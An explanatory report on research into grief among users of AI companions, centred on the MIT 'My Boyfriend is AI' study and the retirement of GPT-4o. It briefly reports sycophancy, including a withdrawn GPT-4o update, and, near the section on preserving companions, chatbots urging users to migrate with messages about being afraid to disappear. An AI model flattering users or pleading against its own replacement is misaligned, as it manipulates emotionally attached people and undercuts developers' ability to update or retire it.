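# Model updates and grief over lost AI partners in the "My Boyfriend is AI" study

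## The study, the community and the withdrawal of GPT-4o

An AI companion is a chatbot persona that a user treats as a friend or partner. Several companies sell apps for this purpose, such as Replika and Character.AI, but many people have found their companion in ChatGPT, OpenAI's general-purpose chatbot, after first opening it for help with something else. Users don't own the software these relationships depend on. OpenAI can change the language model that produces ChatGPT's replies, or the instructions, safety rules and voice around that model, which is called a model update. It can also withdraw a model so that users can no longer choose it, which is called a model retirement. Some users have responded to both updates and retirements with the kind of grief that people ordinarily feel for a person.

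In September 2025 six researchers at MIT released *My Boyfriend is AI*, a paper about one community of such users. Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues analysed 1,506 posts from the Reddit forum r/MyBoyfriendIsAI and sorted them into six themes, one of which was coping with model updates and loss. OpenAI had launched a new model, GPT-5, the month before the paper's release and removed the popular GPT-4o on the same day, so the sample includes posts from people who had just lost access to a companion.

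### The authors

The paper's findings on grief are the joint work of six researchers. Pat Pataranutaporn, the first author, is an assistant professor of media arts and sciences at MIT, and Pattie Maes, the last, is a professor of media technology. The second through fifth authors are graduate students Sheer Karny, Chayapatr Archiwaranguprok, Constanze Albrecht and Auren Liu.

Albrecht is a doctoral researcher in the Media Lab's Cyborg Psychology group. Her MIT Media Lab profile, *Constanze Albrecht*, lists bachelor's degrees in engineering science and psychology from two Munich universities and a master's in neuroinformatics, the computational study of the nervous system, from Zurich. Her Foresight Institute biography, also titled *Constanze Albrecht*, gives her current focus as using AI methods to study how the brain works.

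Albrecht discussed the study in the *MIT Technology Review* article *It's surprisingly easy to stumble into a relationship with an AI chatbot*. "People don't set out to have emotional relationships with these chatbots," she told Williams. She said the systems are emotionally skilled enough to draw in people who only wanted information, and that the same could happen to anyone who uses them normally. Her claim goes somewhat further than the paper, in which roughly six in ten of the posts that mentioned how a relationship began described an accident and four in ten a deliberate search.

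### The community and its rules

r/MyBoyfriendIsAI dates from August 2024. It had more than 27,000 members at the time of the study and about 48,000 by early 2026. Members introduce their companions, post pictures of themselves as a couple, trade technical advice and console one another when something goes wrong.

The moderators admit only adults and forbid AI personas that look like minors. Outside a few designated threads, a human must have written at least 95% of each post. The moderators also ban discussion of whether chatbots are conscious or have feelings of their own. Because of these rules, researchers can't use the forum to learn how teenagers use AI companions, and the scarcity of open claims about sentience is weak evidence about what members privately believe.

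ChatGPT or another OpenAI system was the companion's platform in 36.7% of the posts, compared with 2.6% for Character.AI and 1.6% for Replika. Replika's users have their own forum, so these figures describe this community and not the wider market for AI companions. An OpenAI decision about one product can therefore affect a large share of the community's members on the same day.

### What makes up a companion on ChatGPT

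A companion on ChatGPT is made up of several parts rather than one program or file. Each time the user sends a message, ChatGPT's software assembles a long text containing OpenAI's instructions, the user's custom instructions (saved text that directs how the chatbot behaves in every conversation), notes from saved memory, sometimes material from earlier chats, and the current conversation up to the new message. The model processes this text and generates a reply piece by piece. The process starts again with the next message.

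The model is a very large set of numbers that OpenAI fixes in training, and talking to it does not change them. Users can easily miss this. One member of the forum advised others to object whenever a companion's tone slips and to praise it when the tone is right, because with enough repetition "it learns". But only text accumulates, as corrections in the chat, notes in memory and longer custom instructions. Another member planned a document with entries for the companion's mood, health, sleep and hunger, and wanted the chatbot to draw a random number for each before a conversation so that the persona would vary from day to day. All of this work depends on a model that the user cannot save.

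| Part | Who controls it | What an update can change |
|---|---|---|
| Model | OpenAI; the user picks from those on offer | Wording, warmth, humour, length, ability |
| Developer's instructions | OpenAI | Default tone and personality |
| Safety rules | OpenAI | What the chatbot refuses, and which model handles a sensitive message |
| Voice | OpenAI; the user picks from those on offer | Sound, pace and the model behind spoken replies |
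| Saved memory | The user can edit or delete it; OpenAI designs how it works | What the chatbot stores and how it uses the notes |
| Custom instructions | The user | The text stays, but a new model may follow it differently |
| Chat history | The user can keep or delete it | Old messages stay; later replies may differ |

OpenAI has changed GPT-4o several times without changing its name in the menu. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a January 2025 update made the model more enthusiastic with emoji, and early testers of a March update reported fewer of them. OpenAI released another update on 25 April and withdrew it four days later because of sycophancy, the tendency of a model to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Someone who talked to GPT-4o from the start of January to the end of April had used at least four versions of it.

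A company can change a chatbot's tone by changing its instructions, without releasing a new model. In January 2026, OpenAI made the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant, a later model, more conversational by editing its system prompt, the text the company places before every conversation.

Safety rules also limit what users can achieve with their own text. OpenAI's Model Spec, a document about how its models ought to behave, ranks instructions by authority, from highest to lowest: root, system, developer, user, guideline. Nobody can override a root-level rule within a conversation. In October 2025 the company added a root-level section that discourages language likely to foster isolation or emotional reliance on the chatbot, including when someone sees it as a companion. A custom instruction that asks for a devoted partner ranks below that section. Actual replies can depart from the Model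 Spec, but a companion could have become more reserved that autumn even if the user's saved text had not changed.

In late September 2025, users who had chosen GPT-4o found that another model was answering their emotional or sensitive messages, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI). Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, publicly explained the switch as a safety measure. OpenAI's notes for 3 October confirm that the company was directing sensitive parts of conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to other models. ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked.

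Chat history remains after a model is retired. The user can open a conversation that goes back months and read every old message, but a different model writes the next reply. ChatGPT's voice feature also remained. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* explains that it runs on a separate model from the text version of GPT-4o, so retiring the text model did not change it.

### August 2025: removal and return

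OpenAI introduced GPT-4o in May 2024. According to 量子位, many users liked its relaxed manner and felt that it understood what they left unsaid.

On 7 August 2025, the date in its *ChatGPT — Release Notes*, OpenAI launched GPT-5, made it the default and removed GPT-4o from the menu. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that there had been no deprecation period, when a company keeps an old product running after announcing its end. He wrote that GPT-4o's sudden removal could be an unpleasant loss for people who already relied on it for advice about their lives.

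In a Reddit question-and-answer session with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, many users complained that the new model was duller and asked for the old one back. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quoted a user who credited GPT-4o with help through anxiety, depression and "some of the darkest periods of my life". The reaction extended beyond English-speaking users. Heidelberg University's *Your 5 is Not My 4o*, a small ethnography of Chinese users, found people on the platform Xiaohongshu debating whether any human could bear the emotional needs they had been taking to the chatbot.

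Grace Huckins interviewed several of the affected users for *MIT Technology Review* that month, in *Why GPT-4o's sudden shutdown left people grieving*. All were women between 20 and 40, and all but one regarded GPT-4o as a romantic partner. The exception, a Norwegian student named June, was in a late-night writing session when the replies turned forgetful and mechanical. Some of the women had human partners, and all reported close relationships offline. A few people who agreed to talk to a reporter cannot represent everyone who lost the model, but their accounts are evidence against the assumption that only people without human company were upset.

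Altman relented within days, and OpenAI restored access in two steps. Thurrott's *ChatGPT's Model Picker Brings Back 4o Model Alongside New GPT-5 Controls* reported that GPT-4o returned for ChatGPT Plus subscribers over the weekend of 9 and 10 August, but only behind a "show legacy models" setting. The Heidelberg ethnography dates the restoration to 9 August and reports that Team subscribers also regained access. On 12 August OpenAI put the model back in the ordinary menu for all paying users, whose plans VentureBeat listed as Plus ($20 a month), Team ($30), Pro ($200), Enterprise and Edu, the last two for organisations. Altman promised "plenty of notice" if GPT-4o were ever withdrawn again.

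OpenAI did not restore GPT-4o for users on the free plan. They lost the option to select it in August, six months before the date most accounts give for its retirement.

OpenAI made two further concessions that summer, according to its release notes. On 15 August it made GPT-5 warmer, and on 9 September it kept Standard Voice, an older speech mode that some users regarded as their companion's real voice.

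### Retirement in 2026 and access since

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, along with GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini. It had already announced that the original GPT-5 would also be retired that day. The company wrote that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist, told Fortune (2026) that people in good mental health might cope with losing a favourite chatbot, but that some GPT-4o users were so attached to it that they could grieve.

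Protests resumed immediately, but this time OpenAI did not reverse the removal. On 28 February, about two weeks after the model was withdrawn, some thirty people held a vigil outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters with placards and several hundred paper cranes. In April 2025, before the first removal, supporters had started a petition to keep GPT-4o available. It had 23,930 signatures on 11 October 2026, according to 量子位.

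The model did not vanish everywhere on 13 February. OpenAI sells access to its models in two ways, through ChatGPT and through an API, an interface that lets other companies and individual programmers connect their own software to a model. The two have followed different timetables:

- **13 February 2026.** GPT-4o left the ChatGPT menu for individual subscribers. Existing conversations moved to newer models, which after the next round of retirements in March meant GPT-5.3 Instant or a version of GPT-5.4.
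- **3 April 2026.** Access ended for Business, Enterprise and Edu customers, who had kept GPT-4o inside custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that a user sets up with particular instructions. From that date OpenAI counts the model as fully retired across all plans.
- **23 October 2026.** This was OpenAI's date for ending the earliest API version, which carries the date of the model's debut, 13 May 2024, in its name.
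- **14 January 2027.** The two remaining dated text versions, from August and November 2024, are due to leave the API. OpenAI gave notice of this on 14 October 2026 and recommends a small GPT-6 model as the replacement.

A June 2026 version of OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* first states that GPT-4o is no longer available in ChatGPT, then lists it among the older models that an organisation's administrator can switch on. The list is probably out of date, because it also includes GPT-4.1, which the page's opening describes as retired, and OpenAI's page on the retirement states that no plan keeps GPT-4o after 3 April.

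In early December 2026, a user can still reach GPT-4o by paying for the API and connecting a chat program to it. ChatGPT's instructions, memory and saved conversations do not come with the model, so the user has to supply substitutes by hand. This access is due to end in about six weeks. OpenAI gave three months' notice for the last versions, half the six-month minimum it now states for generally available models and waives only for safety or compliance reasons.

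## What the study found about model updates and loss

Pataranutaporn and colleagues were finishing their collection of posts from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI in August 2025, when OpenAI removed GPT-4o and then brought it back for paying users. They assigned 16.73% of the posts to a theme they named "Coping with AI Model Updates and Loss". Because of how the researchers sorted the posts, not all of those in this theme express grief.

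### How the researchers chose and sorted the posts

The 1,506 posts date from December 2024 to August 2025. Reddit's interface for programmers gave the researchers only the top-ranked posts, those with the most upvotes minus downvotes. In *Frictionless Love*, Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used an archive instead and found 4,160 posts on the forum between August 2024 and October 2025. The MIT sample therefore contains at least a third of what members had posted by August 2025, but only the more popular posts.

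The sorting began with an embedding model, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, which turned each post's title and text together into a list of 768 numbers representing its meaning. Two posts about missing an old version of a companion get similar lists even if they share few words, so a computer can measure how much any two posts differ in meaning.

An algorithm then grouped similar posts into clusters. To choose the number of clusters, the researchers tried every number from 3 to 20. For each number, they added up the squared distances between each post and the centre of its cluster. This total shrinks as clusters are added, because smaller clusters are tighter, so the researchers looked for the point after which another cluster reduced it only slightly. That point was six clusters. They repeated the procedure within the clusters to find smaller themes.

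Claude Sonnet 4, a language model made by Anthropic, then processed a sample of posts from each cluster and wrote a title, a summary and three to six keywords, which the researchers reviewed. "Coping with AI Model Updates and Loss" is a label for a group of similar posts, and the procedure did not include checking each post for signs of grief. The shares of the six clusters add up to 100%, so each post belongs to exactly one. The shares range from 11.62% for community support to 19.85% for couple photos, and updates and loss ranks fourth.

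The researchers also wrote 19 classifiers, each a set of instructions for Claude Sonnet 4 to answer a fixed question about a post, such as which platform it mentions or which harms it describes. They applied the classifiers to all 1,506 posts, regardless of cluster.

### The posts about updates and loss

The paper gives percentages rather than counts, but the counts can be calculated. The cluster contains 16.73% of the 1,506 posts, or 252. The paper describes the cluster's sub-themes as shares "of all discussions", but this cannot mean the whole sample, because the sub-theme at 26.98% would then have 406 posts, more than the cluster contains. As shares of 252, all six percentages give almost exact whole numbers.

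| Sub-theme | Share of the cluster | Posts (derived) | Share of the sample (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rupture and bereavement | 26.98% | 68 | 4.5% |
| Drift within a version | 22.22% | 56 | 3.7% |
| Preservation strategies | 22.22% | 56 | 3.7% |
| Cost of access | 21.03% | 53 | 3.5% |
| Comparison of versions | 20.63% | 52 | 3.5% |
| Voice changes | 9.13% | 23 | 1.5% |

The percentages add up to about 122%, so some posts fall under more than one sub-theme.

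In the 68 posts on rupture and bereavement, about one in 22 of the sample, members described companions they no longer recognised, particularly after the change from GPT-4o to GPT-5. One wrote, "I am grieving because they are nothing like themselves on GPT-5."

The count of 68 could overstate the number of posts that express grief, because a member can describe a rupture without mourning. It could also be too low, because each post has only one cluster and some accounts of loss ended up in other clusters. In the cluster on dating and romance, a member who lost access to GPT-4o for a week felt as if "my heart was ripped from my chest". Another could not stop crying after an AI husband of ten months rejected a declaration of love, and blamed a change to the model. In the cluster on ChatGPT, a member reported that a glitch had deleted most of a deep conversation and left the companion without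 its memory.

Drift is a change that members noticed while the model's name stayed the same. After some time away, one member said of a companion called Azrael that "he feels kinda...different?" OpenAI changed GPT-4o several times without renaming it, so impressions like this may be accurate. But replies also vary with saved memory, the conversation so far and chance, so a post alone can't show why a companion seemed different.

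Members who compared versions tended to find the newer ones worse companions. One who was using both GPT-4o and GPT-5 complained about GPT-4o's message limits but added that "5 feels kinda heartless in comparison". OpenAI had put GPT-4o behind a subscription, and a member who wanted to get back a companion on that model wrote, "I've applied for the 13 hours work shift just to earn the money".

The posts about voice changes concern how companions behave as well as how they sound. One member disliked the new pitch and tone, but the larger complaint was that "my companion seems to have no idea of what our relationship is". A new voice can come with a different model that changes what the companion says. The remaining sub-theme, preservation strategies, covers advice on keeping a companion recognisable from one version to the next.

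### Memory, dependency and harm

According to the classifiers, 13.1% of all posts discussed memory and continuity, 9.5% showed emotional dependency or addiction, and 71.0% mentioned no harm.

The last figure includes posts that give no information about harm, such as couple photos and questions about custom instructions, though the paper's overview treats it as the share reporting no negative effects. The researchers considered 90.0% of posts relevant to the question of harm, which leaves about 19% of the sample in which the classifier found harm.

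The study does not report a separate rate for grief after model updates. It puts a quotation about such grief under dependency: "When he was taken away, I felt like a good friend had died". The researchers introduce this as grief from permanent separation, but a longer extract from the same post, quoted in their passage on therapeutic benefits, shows that the member got the companion back and did not think the relationship unhealthy. The member would probably have disputed the dependency label. People can grieve for something without having depended on it to a harmful degree, so the 9.5% figure for dependency cannot be used as a rate of grief.

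### Weaknesses of the evidence

Using only top-ranked posts could overstate or understate the share of posts about loss. A moving account of losing a companion may attract votes that a short complaint does not, while members who gave up on AI companions after an update may have left without posting. The researchers acknowledge that their sample may overrepresent popular or sensational experiences, and that a forum that welcomes positive accounts is likely to produce favourable portrayals. These limitations also affect their finding that 25.4% of posts described a clear net benefit from AI companionship and 3.0% a clear net harm.

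GPT-5 launched on 7 August and data collection ended the same month, so the sample includes at most three and a half weeks of reactions. For paying subscribers, who soon got GPT-4o back, the study recorded a brief loss followed by relief. It doesn't cover reactions to the model's permanent retirement in 2026. The paper doesn't break the cluster down by date, so it is unclear how many of the 252 posts came after GPT-5's launch.

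Some evidence suggests that early reactions were a fair guide to later ones, at least among ordinary users. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of how Reddit users responded to new chatbot models, found that the pattern of reactions in roughly the first nine days after GPT-5's release correlated at 0.78 with the pattern over the full period. Complaints from this wider group included poor fiction critiques and invented facts, so people can dislike a new model without having lost a companion.

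The classifiers are only moderately reliable. The researchers checked them by running the same task with GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model. For questions that allow several answers, the two models had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.506. This measure divides the number of labels that both models assigned by the number that either assigned. If one model marks a post as showing dependency and the other marks it as showing both dependency and confusion about reality, the score is 0.5.

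For questions with a single answer, the average Spearman correlation was 0.516, where 1 means the two models ranked the posts identically. This measure suits answers that run from low to high and is hard to interpret for questions such as a post's emotional tone. Both results are averages across many classifiers, so they cannot be used to judge how reliable the 9.5% figure for dependency is. The comparison was also between two models rather than between a model and human readers, and two models can make the same mistake.

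The researchers did not measure grief clinically. They did not give users questionnaires or follow them over time, so a post by someone who was upset for an evening counts the same as a post by someone who mourned for months. Their evidence shows that some members described a model update as a bereavement, but not what proportion of users grieve or how long the grief lasts.

### How common such posts are in later studies

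Researchers have since counted posts on similar subjects in larger samples. For *Large Language Lovers*, Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026) collected 2,464 posts and 39,403 comments from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI between October and December 2025. They included the newest posts as well as the top-ranked ones, so popularity had less influence on the result. They then used an algorithm to sort each post, together with its comments, by topic. The algorithm's choice matched theirs in 78% of the 50 threads they labelled by hand.

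Fabes (2026), in *Me and My Bot*, searched AI companion forums for phrases such as "my AI" and "soulmate". Three language models coded each of the 5,504 posts by majority vote. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) reports a search for posts about discontinuation, meaning any event that disrupts a user's existing bond with an AI companion, whether or not the developer caused it. A language model apparently flagged 1,086 of the 4,755 usable posts from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI.

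| Study | Material | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pataranutaporn and colleagues | 1,506 top-ranked posts | Updates and loss | 17% |
| Lee and colleagues | 2,000 threads with an assigned topic | Reactions to model changes and limitations | 14% |
| Fabes | 5,504 posts from eight communities | Personality change, memory, comparison and migration | 17% |
| *"Death" of a Chatbot* | 4,755 posts | Discontinuation of any kind | About 23% |

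The shares are similar enough to suggest that the MIT figure was not peculiar to its sample. But they describe discussion topics and do not show how many people were mourning. Of the 283 threads that Lee and colleagues placed under model changes and limitations, only 62 were mainly about a new model altering a companion's replies. Another 89 were about refusals and safety rules, and 60 were about sensitive messages being automatically switched to a different model.

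Fabes also coded the emotion in each post. Of 522 posts about the continuity of the poster's own companion, 24.52% were negative, 29.31% were positive, 9.39% were mixed, and the rest contained no emotional language. The search phrases favoured affection, which may have made the sample more positive than the forums as a whole. Even so, there can clearly be many posts about continuity and far fewer about grief.

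People complained about updates before GPT-5. In *Technically Love*, Chang, Huh-Yoo and Razi (2026) examined 3,292 posts from 2017 to 12 August 2025 by people who said they had a romantic or sexual relationship with an AI. Five forums devoted to Replika and Character.AI supplied 93.6% of the posts. Technical issues were the subject of 31.04% of posts and platform rules the subject of 25.73%, while about 6% were openly affectionate accounts of the relationship. The odds that a post was about platform rules rose by about 36% a year. Some people described software changes as breakups, but the researchers did not code emotions, so they cannot say how often this happened.

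### Whether distress rose after updates

Researchers need to compare the same forum before and after an update to tell whether its community became more distressed, because a count of posts cannot show this. Lee and colleagues compared posts on r/MyBoyfriendIsAI before and after GPT-5's release, using a dictionary that scores words for how pleasant they are and how much control they convey. Language on the forum had been growing slightly more pleasant before the release. The immediate change was small, but afterwards the language grew less pleasant and conveyed less and less control. Pleasantness fell by about 0.00033 a day on a scale from 0 to 1, a rate that would lower the average score by only about 0.03 over a hundred days.

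The timing makes it hard to attribute this decline to GPT-5 alone. OpenAI began switching sensitive conversations to other models in September, and threads about that practice had the least pleasant wording of any topic. Threads about new models altering a companion's replies were only mildly negative. The sampling may also have contributed, because the newest posts all date from after the release, while the older part of the sample consists largely of popular posts. In the same researchers' survey and interviews, some people preferred GPT-5, including one who said the companion was "no longer mindlessly sycophantic".

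Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison in *Disrupted Companionship*. They listed 30 times a company changed or ended an AI companion service, and analysed 19 of them using 7.1 million posts and comments from 44 forums. For each one, they compared the 90 days before the change with the two weeks after it. They used classifiers to estimate the daily share of posts expressing anxiety, stress, depression, loneliness or suicidal thoughts, and a word list to score the emotional tone and intensity of grief-related language.

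Their statistical model can be written in simplified form as:

expected level on day *t* = baseline + β*t* + control forums + θ + ψ*t*

Here *t* is 0 on the day of the change, β is the existing trend, and the last two terms apply only from day 0. θ is the immediate jump and ψ is the change in the daily trend. The control forums, which covered films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa, helped separate the effect of the change from other events on Reddit at the time.

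Across the 19 occasions, anxiety, stress, suicidal expression and the intensity of grief-related language all jumped when the change took effect. Several measures jumped more when a company had removed or severely restricted something the relationship relied on. Do and colleagues include the withdrawal of GPT-4o among these cases. They exclude the April 2025 update that made the model sycophantic, because users could still access the same model.

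This is stronger evidence of distress than the MIT study offers, but it does not show that a typical update causes distress. The researchers included a change only if it cut off access entirely or drew a documented negative reaction from users, so updates that nobody minded were left out. The results also describe forums rather than individuals, so the share of anxious posts can rise either because members feel worse or because members who already felt bad post more.

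Reactions also differ between products. In 2023 the company behind Replika removed erotic roleplay from the app. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes research that compared Reddit posts about this change with posts about the switch to GPT-5. Both caused a backlash, but Replika users expressed more sadness and more often said the companion's personality was completely gone. In both groups, people who described the chatbot as an attachment partner were more likely to use language indicating poor mental health.

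The same research team tested whether users would mourn a lost companion or only be disappointed. They asked Replika users to imagine losing their companion, and to imagine losing a favourite app, brand, game character, voice assistant, car or pet. Users expected to be about as disappointed over the companion as over the other things, but to mourn it more than any of them except the pet.

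## How users decide whether a companion has survived an update

Users judge whether a companion has survived an update mainly by how it responds. They can feel that it has gone even though they usually still have the same account, the old conversations and a chatbot that answers to the companion's name. Pataranutaporn and colleagues quote one member of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI who compared a model change to "losing a familiar voice". This member's companions ran on GPT-4o and two other OpenAI models, and their recognisable personalities had taken months of conversation to form.

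### What users are attached to

In May 2026, Albrecht discussed how such attachments begin in *My AI Boyfriend*, an episode of Laurie Segall's technology podcast *Mostly Human*. According to StationLM's machine transcript (*My AI Boyfriend*, 2026), which calls her "Constance", she repeated that people don't go to a chatbot looking for a partner. Its personalised replies then make them feel unconditionally supported and less lonely, and a bond develops. They can reach it at any time and don't feel judged. Albrecht connected this appeal with sycophancy, since the models can be too nice. She also thought that users might be unable to describe what the relationship gives them, because they never went looking for it. If so, they will struggle to write instructions that make a new model provide it.

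Albrecht's colleagues discussed grief in the episode, though she did not. Pataranutaporn said that people who think they are dating an AI companion are really dating the company behind it, because the company's policies shape how the model behaves.

Unconditional support is probably only part of what users value. In *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT*, Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026) use the same Reddit data as in their *Large Language Lovers*, along with 13 interviews and 43 survey responses. Some participants counted being "called out" by their companion as a milestone in the relationship, and some felt that disagreement showed it had a mind of its own. Others missed GPT-4o's humour and spontaneity. Users could therefore fail to recognise their companion in a new model even if it is just as supportive as the old one.

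### Ways of preserving a companion

Members of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI have developed several ways to carry a companion from one model to the next. One member recommended asking the chatbot to describe its own style in detail, then pasting the description, which the member called "voice DNA", into the custom instructions whenever the chatbot's tone drifted. Another, who said the couple had "never lost each other" in the move from GPT-4o to GPT-5, listed four more practices.

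| Practice | What it can restore | What it cannot restore |
|---|---|---|
| Saved description of style ("voice DNA") | Typical wording, tone and length of replies | Habits the description leaves out, or behaviour that safety rules prevent |
| Logs or PDFs of important conversations | Facts about the relationship and examples for a new model to imitate | The old model's reply to a new message |
| Custom GPT | The same instructions in every new chat | A model that OpenAI has withdrawn |
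| Retelling shared history | The couple's story, within the current conversation | The story in later chats, unless the user or ChatGPT saves it |
| Daily ritual | A routine that the user can keep up with any model | Any quality of the replies themselves |

The first four practices give the new model more text to read, though it may not follow that text as the old model did. A ritual can work without changing the replies. The member who recommended one suggested doing something small and symbolic every day and wrote, "That's where real continuity lives." For this member, the companion's survival depended partly on what the user kept doing.

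Lee and colleagues found similar practices. Some participants kept long memory documents in Google Docs or the note-taking program Obsidian, and regularly trimmed them because a chatbot can use only a limited amount of text. Many repeated "anchor words", phrases or shared cues meant to bring back the familiar personality. The researchers describe these words as tying the personality to a stable representation inside the model, but interviews cannot establish that. A simpler explanation is that the words work when saved notes or earlier messages link them to a certain tone. One participant used "glow" instead of "love" to avoid triggering safety rules.

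How much text a user has to work with depends on how the companion began. One participant started with a role-play of a television character, which gave the companion a defined personality from the start. Others let a personality emerge through conversation and wrote instructions afterwards, or never wanted to specify a personality.

Several participants moved their companions from ChatGPT to another chatbot, such as Claude, Grok or Gemini, by copying over the instructions and memory documents. One reported that the companion on Grok said all the same things as before, "maybe a little less poetic". Another moved to a model on a personal computer, which a company cannot withdraw in the same way. These accounts do not test whether the methods work. The researchers recruited through AI companion communities and TikTok accounts about the subject, so they were less likely to meet people who had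 tried to restore a companion, failed and given up.

Sometimes the chatbot's own reply convinces a user that the companion has gone. A member in the 2025 study reported that GPT-5 told them that it was "not a continuity, not the same being" and that it would not pretend otherwise. Pataranutaporn and colleagues call this "meta-awareness", but the reply doesn't show that GPT-5 had any special insight into the earlier companion. GPT-5 is a different model from GPT-4o, but whether the companion is also different is a matter of interpretation. A chatbot can produce either answer depending on its training, instructions and the conversation so far. In Lee and colleagues' study, by contrast, some participants' companions encouraged them to move to another platform, in some cases with messages about being afraid to disappear.

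### How users explain the change

In *"Death" of a Chatbot*, Rachel Poonsiriwong, Chayapatr Archiwaranguprok and Pat Pataranutaporn studied how people interpret changes in their AI companions. Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn also worked on the *My Boyfriend is AI* study. In January 2026, the researchers collected 830,448 posts from r/CharacterAI, r/Replika, r/Chatbots, r/MyBoyfriendIsAI and r/AIRelationships. Of these posts, 307,717 still had usable text.

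Two of the researchers each read the same random sample of 500 posts and agreed that 50 of them (10%) concerned discontinuation. They then used GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model, to search the whole collection for posts worth reading closely. They analyzed these using grounded theory, in which researchers develop categories from the material instead of starting with a hypothesis. They began with 200 posts and continued in rounds of about 100, looking for cases that did not fit their categories. They stopped after about 800 posts, when two rounds in a row had added nothing new to the categories.

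The search results do not reliably show how common such posts are. GPT-5 mini flagged 68 of the 500 posts in the validation sample (13.6%), and the researchers judged 27 of those to be false alarms. In the full collection, it flagged 86,551 posts (28.1%). So large a gap is very unlikely to arise by chance if the 500 posts were a fair sample, and the researchers do not explain it. Their introduction still mentions more than 80,000 posts about endings. The figure of about 23% for r/MyBoyfriendIsAI comes from the same search, so it is probably too high as well.

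The close reading produced a scheme that starts with a triangle of user, companion and infrastructure (the model and the platform). Many users saw the companion as separate from the infrastructure. One wrote, "We started on GPT, and now he's running in Kindroid", a companion app. All but one of Lee and colleagues' interviewees likewise saw the platform as a conduit for their companion. Some users in the close reading also distinguished the companion from the standard chatbot, and thought the standard chatbot had interrupted when a reply sounded generic.

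Users' way of thinking about this doesn't match how ChatGPT works, because no companion is stored apart from the model and the text it reads. A small minority of users in *"Death" of a Chatbot* had a view closer to how the system works. One, who had an AI "family" on GPT-4o, concluded that GPT-5 versions would have the same memories but "wouldn't be the same beings".

Within this triangle, the researchers identified three judgements that went together with different reactions:

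- **How far the user treats the companion as a person.** Users who gave it a name, gendered pronouns and a role such as soulmate tended to write of grief or heartbreak. Those who treated it more like a tool tended to be annoyed by a fault in the service.
- **Whether the change is final.** Users who thought it was reversible often kept trying to repair the companion. Those who thought it was permanent were more likely to look back on the relationship and move on.
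- **Where the change came from.** Users could blame the platform or think that the companion itself had changed. A few saw no difference between the two, and others had ended the relationship themselves.

Suppose two people each have a companion they regard as a partner, and OpenAI replaces GPT-4o with GPT-5 for both of them on the same day. Both companions become colder, and both people are heartbroken. The first person believes that the partner is still there but that OpenAI is holding it captive. This person pastes in old conversations, asks other users for ways around the restrictions, and starts again each time the familiar personality fades. One user in such a cycle wrote, "I'm addicted and I can't stop this cyclical sequence of pain".

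The second person believes that the companion has become someone else and that the old one is permanently dead. With no intact partner to rescue, this person mourns, looks back on the relationship and gradually accepts the loss. An observer could not tell from the word "death" alone which of the two interpretations a user held, because some users spoke of a companion's death and then of "reincarnating" it on another platform.

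The paper's summary table does not fit this account. It lists repeated repair attempts as the usual response to both the captive partner and the permanent death. It also lists them for relationships that users ended themselves, although the text reports that those users made fewer attempts. The text is more reliable because it explains the difference and reports that users who thought the companion itself had changed rarely discussed fixing it.

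The scheme plausibly describes the posts, but it doesn't show that a user's interpretation causes the reaction. The researchers usually write that strong anthropomorphism "co-occurs" with intense grief, which their evidence supports. Elsewhere they write that users' interpretations "systematically determine" emotional responses, which their evidence doesn't support. Great distress may instead lead people to choose more personal language. What people write also depends on why they are posting. Someone asking for a repair probably hopes that one is possible, while a farewell may not mention whether it is, as the researchers acknowledge.

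The researchers also read single posts rather than following the same people over time. Someone who tried in August to rescue a partner they believed was captive could have been mourning it as dead by October. r/CharacterAI supplied about five-sixths of the flagged posts, so the posts the researchers read at random probably came heavily from users of one role-play app.

The researchers argue that users' reactions depended more on how they interpreted an update than on the update itself. Do and colleagues, however, found that several signs of distress rose more when a company had removed something the relationship relied on, which is one reason for caution. Interpretation could still explain why two people react differently to the same update, while the size of the change affects how many people are distressed.

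### Ambiguous loss, Replika and Soulmate

Poonsiriwong and colleagues explain the cycle of repairs using family therapist Pauline Boss's concept of ambiguous loss, a loss without a clear ending because the lost one is neither fully present nor fully gone. An altered companion fits this description well because the old messages remain and the chatbot still replies, but the user no longer recognises it. Other people may also dismiss or mock the user's grief.

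People who ended the relationship themselves knew what had happened and why, and they more often moved on. One set firm rules against returning to the chat, sending "one last message" or looking for a replacement. Another, whose companion had helped them come out as transgender, said goodbye to it to live more fully offline. But people who choose to leave may have been more ready for the relationship to end, so their experience does not show that having a choice would help everyone.

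Hoping for a companion's return can be realistic, because companies have restored earlier versions before. Paying ChatGPT users got GPT-4o back within days in August 2025, and many Replika users got their old companions back in 2023. In February of that year, the Italian data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexually inappropriate content. Replika responded by removing erotic roleplay worldwide, and companions that had taken part in intimate scenes now answered, "let's change the subject". On 24 March, the company let people who had joined before 1 February go back to the earlier version.

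Replika users kept their companions through the update, but many felt rejected by them. In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) proposed that the distress came from "identity discontinuity", the perception that the original companion had gone. They drew on earlier research into how people judge whether a human being is still the same person, in which changes to morality or personality seemed more disruptive than changes to memories or desires. This could explain why a companion that keeps all its memories can seem like a stranger after it rejects a partner. The researchers expected that adding a feature could have the same effect if it made the relationship less personal.

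Ru (2026) reports in *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* that the same team later compared this change with the launch of GPT-5, using 54,861 online posts and seven surveys, and found that more people wrote about wanting the earlier version back after the updates.

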